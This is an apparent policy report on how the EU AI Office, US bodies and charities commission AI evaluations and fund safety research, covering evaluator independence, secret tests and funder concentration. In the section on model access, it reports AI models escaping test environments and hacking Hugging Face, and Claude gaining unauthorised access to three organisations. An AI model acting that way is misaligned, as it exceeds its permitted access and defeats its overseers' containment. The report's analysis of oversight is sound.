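| Equistamp | Subcontractor | Building the tests |

SecureBio (2026) says that its share of the work is to supply tests it has already built, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, and to write new ones for threats that existing tests miss. It will also give the tests to human experts, because the AI Office can't tell much from a model's score of 40% without knowing what a trained virologist would score.

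SecureBio also tests models for the companies that the AI Office supervises. OpenAI lists the Virology Capabilities Test among the outside assessments of GPT-5, and SecureBio tested a later OpenAI model before its release in 2026. The overlap is useful because an evaluator who has worked with unreleased models knows what they can do. But that access depends on OpenAI's goodwill, which a harsh report to the AI Office could put at risk.

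Technopolis Group, a consultancy, won the work on sociotechnical risks. Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO, the non-profit Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The project runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028, and the team's tasks include designing a "technical compliance toolkit". Technopolis previously helped the AI Office prepare the code of practice, the voluntary guide that developers can follow to comply with the Act. It therefore knows the code well, but may be slow to notice where it doesn't work.

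FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, where its job is red-teaming.

### Tests that only the Commission can see

Developers who know a test's questions can train a model to score higher on it without changing the risk the model poses. This can also happen by accident, because developers train models on text from the internet, where published questions end up.

The AI Office can check for this with a secret test. Suppose it writes 400 questions, publishes a random half and keeps the rest secret. A year later, a new model answers 90% of the published questions correctly and 70% of the secret ones. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 12 to 28. Because the split was random, the most likely explanation is that the model had learned the published questions. The AI Office wouldn't know whether the developer had meant to cheat, but it would know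 that the score on the secret questions was more reliable.

In the CBRN lot, secrecy also matters for safety, because a good set of questions could itself help somebody build a weapon.

The drawback of secrecy is that only a few people, rather than the whole field, will check the test. Other laboratories could find the fault in Valisure's ranitidine measurements because Valisure had published its method. If a secret manipulation test counted ordinary advice as manipulation, the AI Office might not find out until it had accused a company and the company's lawyers and experts could inspect the evidence. By then the test would no longer be fully secret.

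Keeping the tests secret also depends on the contractors, some of whom test models for developers too. It is already too late to keep the ready-made tests secret. OpenAI's models, for example, have already been run on the Virology Capabilities Test, though the company offers testers who need it an arrangement under which it keeps no record of their prompts.

Participants at a meeting of the international network of testing institutes left open the question of how much government testers should publish, according to UK AISI. The Canadian AI Safety Institute has argued for "maximum transparency" about the aim and method of a test, while withholding dangerous details. The AI Office could follow this advice by publishing its risk models, its scoring rules and a sample of retired questions. It could pay scientists outside the consortium to read the rest in confidence. Manipulation tests need less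 secrecy than CBRN tests, because publishing them would not help anyone build a weapon.

### Charitable money for the AI Office's tests

The AI Office's contracts don't pay for all the work on its tests. Founders Pledge gave $700,000 for manipulation tests in two grants, to FAR.AI and Apart Research. FAR.AI's grant is for evaluations for the manipulation consortium, and Apart Research's grant paid for a six-month task force. Together, the grants are worth about 40% of an average lot.

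The case for the grants is mainly that they are faster than public tenders. The AI Office announced its tender in spring 2025, took bids until late August, and had contractors at work early in 2026, about six months before it could enforce anything. Founders Pledge argued that the non-profits needed money before enforcement began, and a charity can make a grant in weeks. It can also fund tests for a risk that most developers don't track, while a public authority still decides what to do with the results.

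But Founders Pledge has policy aims of its own. It gave the Centre for Long-Term Resilience the $100,000 for the campaign to defend the UK's AI safety institutions, and it gave $301,600 to Future Matters, a Berlin non-profit that helps about 130 organisations in AI policy and biosecurity share information and align their strategies. These two grants made up about a third of the $1.16 million it gave out.

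FAR.AI's results may still be right. Founders Pledge is defending the institutions that test AI rather than seeking a fine against a particular company, and it would be embarrassed if a test were discredited under cross-examination. But those institutions look more necessary when their tests find something alarming. An evaluator who hopes for another grant might, without being dishonest, choose the broader of two reasonable definitions of manipulation. A company facing a fine would mention the grant even if it hadn't affected the results.

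The grants also influence the AI Office's agenda. The office chose manipulation as one of its five risks, but because of a charity's money, it will probably get more work on manipulation than on sociotechnical risks, regardless of which is worse.

The AI Office would do better to accept the money on published terms, because refusing it would leave the office with weaker tests. Founders Pledge has announced the amounts and its reasons, but not whether the AI Office agreed to the grants or set conditions. The office could list all outside money that supports its contractors' work, bar funders from seeing results before it does, and have a team without such funding repeat any test it plans to use against a company.

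### Scoring evaluators on independence

The AI Office is also working out how to judge the evaluators that developers hire. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the subject, and 19 organisations took part on 15 July. In October the office published its current views in a report. It wants to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence to decide how far to rely on their findings when a developer cites those findings as evidence of compliance.

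The summary of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes independence as freedom from the "managerial, financial or operational influence" of the provider, the company that makes the model. It mentions no other source of influence, such as a foundation with policy aims. Participants suggested criteria for scoring financial and managerial independence. The office notes that its views may change.

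Older rules on auditors take the same approach. NTIA, the telecommunications agency in the US Commerce Department, has pointed out that the DSA and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on financial audits, both define an auditor's independence in relation to the audited company. That makes sense when the company pays, because the main danger is leniency. If a campaigning foundation pays, the danger is that the evaluator will exaggerate problems. An evaluator could be rated fully independent of Google while depending entirely on one foundation for money.

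The scoring wouldn't apply to the FAR.AI grant in any case. The workshop covered evaluators that developers engage, and the invitation expressly excluded the independent experts whom the Commission appoints for its own evaluations. Separate rules cover those experts and also concentrate on ties to AI companies. So far, the AI Office has considered money from developers much more than money from charities. That is the right priority because the evidence on company funding is much stronger, but adding one question about other funders would take almost no effort.

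A very strict standard of independence could leave regulators with nobody to hire. There are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, according to an estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Robin Bloomfield, a British safety consultant, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the AI companies. METR, a leading evaluation non-profit, shares a building with some AI company staff and has disclosed that some people on one project had close personal relationships with others. Disclosing such ties and keeping the people concerned off particular projects is more realistic than excluding everyone who has them.

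### How far contracts help without access

Contractors need access to a model to test it. In spring 2026 the AI Office's contractors had started work, but the EU had no access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's new model with unusual hacking ability. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without discussing access. The Commission's spokesman avoided a journalist's question about whether it had requested access. OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber on its own initiative. Britain's AISI had already tested Mythos, although it had no legal power to demand access.

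The Commission could order access to AI models from August, but it began by requesting documents. According to Mondaq, the AI Office sent two sets of requests for information on 29 August. One set went to makers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office.

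The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic is the first serious test of these powers. During the summer, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during security tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, citing Euronews). KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which ones affected European firms, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. The Commission received the replies on 24 November.

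On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers.

The companies disclosed these incidents themselves, so the case did not start with commissioned tests. Testing the models now could not establish how carefully OpenAI had assessed the risk before its models escaped. That evidence is in the company's records, as it was with X and Grok. The contractors can still advise the AI Office on what to ask for, explain whether the answers make sense, and check whether current models still try to escape.

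Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't apply to models in testing, because it exempts research before a product reaches the market. A Commission official replied that the Act does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If the courts accept the lawyers' argument, the AI Office might have good tests for loss of control but no authority to act on a failure that happened before release.

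Hiring outside testers can also add risk. KultureGeek reports that the Claude incidents followed a configuration error at Irregular, Anthropic's outside testing partner, which left the model connected to the internet instead of confined to a simulation. The AI Office's contractors will test models for hacking and loss of control, so the Office should check their containment as carefully as it checks the developers'.

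Access also has limits. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers make decisions that no test result reveals, such as what counts as "safe" and when to stop testing. Lena proposes a public classification of these choices, which would make developers disclose them without telling them how to choose. This would help the AI Office compare companies, since two firms can both report that a model passed even if one stopped testing after a week.

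Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the companies. The AI Office is considering a less direct version called embedded evaluation, in which independent evaluators get access similar to employees' for an extended period. It has announced a workshop for January 2027, where the questions, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*, include what evaluators may publish, on what grounds a company may delay or redact a report, and whether individual evaluators should rotate or observe a cooling-off period. On this last point, at least, the office has recognized that someone who works alongside a company's staff for a year may lose some independence even if the company never pays them.

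### Contracts and promised audits in the United States

Before winning its share of the EU tender, SecureBio had a contract with CAISI, the American testing centre, for biological evaluations. Under both contracts, a public body pays for tests of AI developers' models, but CAISI needs the developer's agreement to test a model.

The White House has relied on audits that companies arrange for themselves. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". According to Reuters, the White House said in December that the companies had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month. The accord does not specify who should pay the auditors, what they may see or whom they report to.

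| | AI Office contractors | CAISI's contract with SecureBio | Accenture at Anthropic | METR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays | The EU, with charities adding money for manipulation tests | The US government | Anthropic | Donors; companies provide some free use of their models |
| Who chooses the evaluator | The AI Office, by tender | CAISI | Anthropic | METR and the company, by agreement |
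| Who can insist on access | The Commission | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

Under a deal between Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture, Accenture's evaluators will work inside Anthropic with access like that of employees, which is more than outside testers usually get. But Anthropic pays for the work directly, and Accenture has a separate business promoting Anthropic's products to other companies. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned this possible conflict of interest. According to CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged the funding problem and wrote that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

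METR avoids direct payment. It investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's invitation, using two employees and a contractor, without accepting a fee. It can afford this because donors committed about $71 million over six months in 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Even so, METR has disclosed that its need for unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) makes the same point about the whole field, which depends on access that companies grant voluntarily.

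Companies also control the timetable. SecureBio, which two governments had hired for its expertise, agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five working days and cut back its plans to fit, but got only four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days. An evaluator with a fifth of that time can still find an obvious danger, but if it finds none, that is weak evidence that the model is safe.

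Evaluators also need employees to speak freely. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says it is committed to embedding external assessors. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Such fear could limit what an evaluator learns even if the dismissals were justified.

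Some American legislators want the government to license evaluators. California's governor signed two bills in September, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state register of AI auditors. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, contains a similar scheme. Fathom, the non-profit that devised the idea, helped to draft it. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue might start "rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing would let the state remove evaluators that did this, but only if someone checked their work.

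Europe's code of practice expects developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access, Fortune (2026) reports, but the AI Act doesn't explicitly require anyone to audit the developers' own evaluations. A European developer's evaluator can therefore face much the same pressures as an American one, though the AI Office can order its own test afterwards.

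## Grant funds for AI safety research and who sets their topics

The AI Office tells its contractors what work to do, whereas grant applicants propose their own projects within topics the funder has announced. One of the best-documented funds is the Alignment Project, which Britain's AISI launched in July 2025 to support research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Governments, charities, investors and AI companies have contributed to it.

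### The Alignment Project's agenda

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* gives the fund two goals: to design AI systems that don't attempt dangerous actions, and to stop the systems that do. AISI listed research questions by discipline, from the theory of computation to cognitive science. Researchers could also propose work that wasn't on the list if it served one of the goals.

AISI openly picked areas that it thought the field undervalued. It explained that some had more detailed questions because its staff or collaborators had already worked on them. Many of the alignment questions were about debate and similar methods. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can spot false claims. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist at the time, had proposed debate with two colleagues in 2018. Any fund has to start from what its staff know, which gives an advantage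 to applicants who share the staff's interests. For other ideas, AISI referred applicants to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research.

Seven outside experts advise on the fund's direction. One works at Google DeepMind. Another, Zico Kolter, was on OpenAI's board when the fund began, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced OpenAI's contribution to the fund but listed Kolter only as a university professor. He became an adviser before OpenAI contributed, so he didn't get the role in return for the money, but the government should still have mentioned his connection to the company.

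### From 800 applications to 60 projects

UK AISI's *How to apply* sets out the selection process, and UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives the results:

1. Researchers sent in an outline by 10 September 2025. AISI received more than 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries.
2. AISI judged each outline on its relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team. It shortlisted 101.
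3. Each shortlisted team had four weeks to work with a "research sponsor", who helped it improve its plan and budget.
4. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the full proposals. Each funder could also score them by its own criteria.
5. Sixty projects won grants of £50,000 to £1 million. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, once researchers have reported on their milestones.

About one applicant in 13 succeeded. Roughly 94% of the rejections came at the outline stage, where applicants had to show that their idea fitted AISI's objectives. The sponsors then helped shape the remaining projects, which gives AISI more say over their content than a funder has when it only accepts or rejects proposals. Sponsors do not sit on the final panel, so they do not judge plans they helped write.

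The winners were more varied than the emphasis on debate might suggest. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and a Stanford team is trying to make the results of AI training more predictable. Another grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio. He is also one of the fund's seven advisers, which AISI didn't mention when it named him as LawZero's founder in its announcement. Bengio may have had nothing to do with the decision, but AISI could easily have added a sentence on how it handled the overlap.

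The government promised a second round for summer 2026, but it did not happen. AISI now says in *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. This may be partly because Irving and two colleagues from the team that ran the fund have left to start Resolution, a non-profit alignment laboratory. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a grant worth more than four times the Alignment Project's first round.

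### What influence companies keep

The Alignment Project's funding grew from £15 million at its launch to £27 million in February 2026, and OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the increase. OpenAI's contribution would pay for 12 of the 60 projects at the average grant of about £450,000.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's money does not influence the selection process and only lets the fund support more projects that have already passed review. The dates support this, since applications had closed five months before OpenAI announced its contribution and AISI had published the agenda even earlier. But the fund's rules let every funder score applications, so they allowed OpenAI to take part in selection. The statement also does not cover Anthropic and Amazon, which had backed the fund from the start.

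Companies can have some influence without scoring grant proposals. AISI needs developers' consent to test their models and would presumably like their money for future funds, so it has reasons to avoid topics they dislike. The Alignment Project's scope suits developers well because it mostly pays for ways to make AI systems safer, which they can use, and not for ways to catch a developer that exaggerates how safe its system is. But AISI wrote the agenda itself and might well have chosen the same scope without any company's money. The test of the companies' influence would be whether AISI could raise as much from them for research on enforcement.

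Gifts of computing power steer research in another way. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* reports that Nvidia promised British researchers $50 million worth of computing a year for five years, mainly to test the safety of AI agents. By comparison, the Alignment Project's first round came to about $36 million. Nvidia's gift will help researchers whose methods need a lot of computing, but they can't use it to pay volunteers in a study of how chatbots affect people.

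At first, the AI companies' own AI Safety Fund kept more distance between the companies and the researchers, because the Meridian Institute administered it. The fund chose subjects such as biosecurity and tests of AI agents through its calls for proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grantees that shared more than $5 million. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum, which is the companies' association, took over the fund, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The fund has announced no new grants in 2026 and seems to be winding down. The Health Effects Institute, whose sponsors include a public body, has lasted far longer.

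### Grants for AI's effects on society

AISI's first grant scheme funded research on systemic safety, a broader subject than alignment. It covers what could go wrong when hospitals, energy grids and financial markets come to rely on AI (UK AISI, *Grants*). Twenty projects received up to £200,000 each, about £4 million in total (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*). A separate Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project for work on problems such as cyberattacks and the misuse of AI.

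The Alignment Project had nearly seven times as much money as the systemic grants. Companies and charities added to the Alignment Project's fund, while AISI lists no such backers for the systemic grants, so the difference doesn't mean that AISI considers alignment seven times as important. Partners can therefore change the balance of a public body's research by choosing which of its schemes to support.

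Some charities pay for subjects that alignment funds leave out. The MacArthur Foundation's Technology in the Public Interest programme covers research on auditing AI, as well as drafting and enforcing AI laws. MacArthur accepts no unsolicited proposals, so its staff decide whom to approach. It also wants laws centred on human rights and equity, so its grantees' findings warrant as much scrutiny as those of groups worried about catastrophes.

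### How concentrated the money is

Manifund, a platform for grants, has collected estimates for 13 charitable funders of AI safety, including itself:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
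| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven others | $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for 72% of the total in 2025 and 54% in 2026. One way to summarise concentration is to square each funder's share of the total (s), add up the squares, and divide 1 by the result:

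effective number of funders = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + …)

The thirteen funders would score 13 if they all gave equal amounts, but they score 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026. Without the OpenAI Foundation, the 2026 score would be 2.4, so the foundation accounts for about half of the improvement. The foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its wealth depends on a company that regulators supervise.

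These figures are rough, because Manifund counts some money twice when one funder gives to another, and some totals include other causes. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a lower figure for its 2025 funding, $351 million for technical AI safety, security and training new people. The table also makes funding look somewhat less concentrated than it is, because the same people give through several organisations. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says that other donors provided just over $200 million in 2025, out of more than $1 billion for all causes. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is providing $34 million.

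Lists of donors can also make researchers look less dependent on a single funder than they are. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five main supporters, including Coefficient Giving and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Coefficient paid $55 million to found that centre in 2019, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of grants and events in the field.

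Charities probably still pay for most AI safety research outside companies and governments, although the genealogy also concludes that government money overtook charitable money around 2023. That conclusion is doubtful because the genealogy counts about $335 million in grants from all sources between 2024 and mid-2026, which is less than Coefficient alone says it committed in 2025. It also leaves out donors' overall totals, and its government figures include the large British programme that became AISI, which tests models as well as funding outsiders.

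### The case against charitable funders

Voters can't remove the people who run a foundation. At Coefficient, a typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. This lets Coefficient act quickly. It approved $10 million towards an institute for mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation, and Resolution's grant took six weeks. But it also means that two people can decide on sums that a public agency would normally put before a panel.

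Private funders can also withdraw support for reasons unrelated to the research. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation because of the researcher's public statements. It was entitled to do so, but researchers who depend on a few private donors may become more careful about what they say in public.

Critics also object that the main funders share assumptions. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) summarises the complaint that AI safety's ties to effective altruism and longtermism have made the field too uniform and shut out other people. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good, and longtermism is the view that the distant future matters greatly in deciding what to do now. A funder with these views may reasonably put extinction ahead of discrimination, but if nearly all funders do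 so, research on discrimination will struggle for money whatever its merits. The expert rankings of research priorities can't settle the matter, because too few people rated fairness and privacy for those topics to get a score.

Bo and colleagues examined another imbalance, between technical work and studies of people using AI. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Most agreed that studies of people were valuable, but said that a shortage of time, money and participants limited this work. Technical researchers tended to value it less and worked less often with other disciplines.

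Researchers in explainable AI built tools that explain an AI system's decisions, assuming that explanations would help people make better decisions. Other researchers tested this assumption on people and found that explanations could make them trust the system too much and make worse decisions. If funders had paid for those tests earlier, researchers might have built different tools.

The survey is only indirect evidence about funders. Most participants came through one conference, the interviewees volunteered, and nobody compared successful and unsuccessful grant applications. Technical researchers would probably complain about funding too. AISI's budgets and Nvidia's gift are better evidence of a bias toward technical research, but that money comes from a government and a company, so charities are not the only cause.

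### The case for them

A company that pays for safety research has a more obvious conflict of interest than a charity, because an alarming result can cost it sales or bring stricter rules. Coefficient could have a similar conflict if it profited from the policies it funds, so it announced in October 2026 that by default it would donate its shares in any AI company it invests in to a malaria charity. Its beliefs could still influence what it funds.

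Irving, who previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives another reason for independent funding. He argues in *Reflections on AISI* that safety work inside AI companies covers a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink. He once thought that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside the companies, and now thinks he was wrong. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, similarly call for steady funding from outside the industry to watch for AI systems that escape human control, and say that philanthropy could pay for it now. A company-funded monitor would probably be less free to report on its sponsor, though all of these writers would like their own field to get more money.

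Charities also funded AI safety research when governments did not. According to the genealogy, Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder, increased its spending on technical AI safety from about $1 million in 2015 to $82 million in 2021, two years before Britain or the United States had an AI safety institute. Without that money, governments would have found far fewer experts to hire. But $30 million of the $43 million Open Philanthropy spent in 2017 went to OpenAI, then a non-profit, so it also helped to build a company that regulators now have to supervise.

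The cancelled second round of the Alignment Project shows that public money can be unreliable too. A sensible response is to keep all these sources and make each easier to check. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the date and amount of every donation of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI safety and related work, but by November it had not published a list of them.

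### Research inside a campaign for a ban

Some organisations both campaign and do research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups in AI safety, turned from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. It wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its leaders lobby for this in person. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, said about six members of Congress dropped in on one meeting to ask questions, according to Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*.

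MIRI also has a technical governance team. Its reports, listed in MIRI's *Our Work*, include a draft international agreement to halt the advance towards superintelligence (November 2025). *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026) covers how inspectors could check whether countries were obeying a ban on such research. Checking this is harder than checking for large training runs, because researchers can develop some ideas with only a few chips.

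MIRI chooses the questions, employs the researchers and publishes the results, so no contract separates the research from the campaign. Readers can still judge much of the work without deciding whether they want a ban. Another of the June reports concerns inference, the running of a finished model. Suppose a data centre declares that it only answers users' questions and keeps a log of them. An inspector can rerun a random sample and compare the answers. If the operator has falsified 1% of the log, the chance that 300 checks include at least one false entry is

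1 − (1 − 0.01)^300 = 95%

Chips round numbers in ways that make two honest runs of the same computation differ slightly. An inspector therefore has to accept small differences, which could hide cheating. According to MIRI's report, software can predict the rounding exactly, so an honest rerun would match perfectly. Any engineer with the right chips can test that claim, regardless of their opinion of MIRI.

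The campaign would prefer to find that violations can be detected, because a ban is easier to defend if inspectors could enforce it. The risk is therefore too much optimism about detection, although people usually suspect campaigners of exaggerating dangers. An AI company that opposed a ban would have the opposite incentive.

MIRI has studied how to detect hidden training from signals that chips give off in normal use. False alarms deserve close attention because an optimistic report might pass over them. Suppose a detector catches 95% of hidden training jobs and wrongly flags 1% of other jobs. If 10 of a data centre's 10,000 jobs are hidden training, the detector will raise about 109 alarms, and only 9 or 10 of them will be real. Inspectors would need a quick way to tell which alarms are real. A team that would be pleased to see the detector fail should also test it on disguised training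 jobs.

MIRI's influence is clearer in its choice of subjects than in any single calculation. Some of its reports address questions with potentially awkward answers, such as whether companies could get around limits by spreading training over many sites, or whether American courts would strike down AI regulation. But judging by their titles and summaries, none of the 23 reports and policy comments on its list is mainly about the harms of a halt, such as delayed medical research. A government considering a ban would have to get research on those harms from somebody else. MIRI's work on verification could be useful even to governments that reject a ban, because the EU has no independent way to check the training figures that AI developers already have to report.
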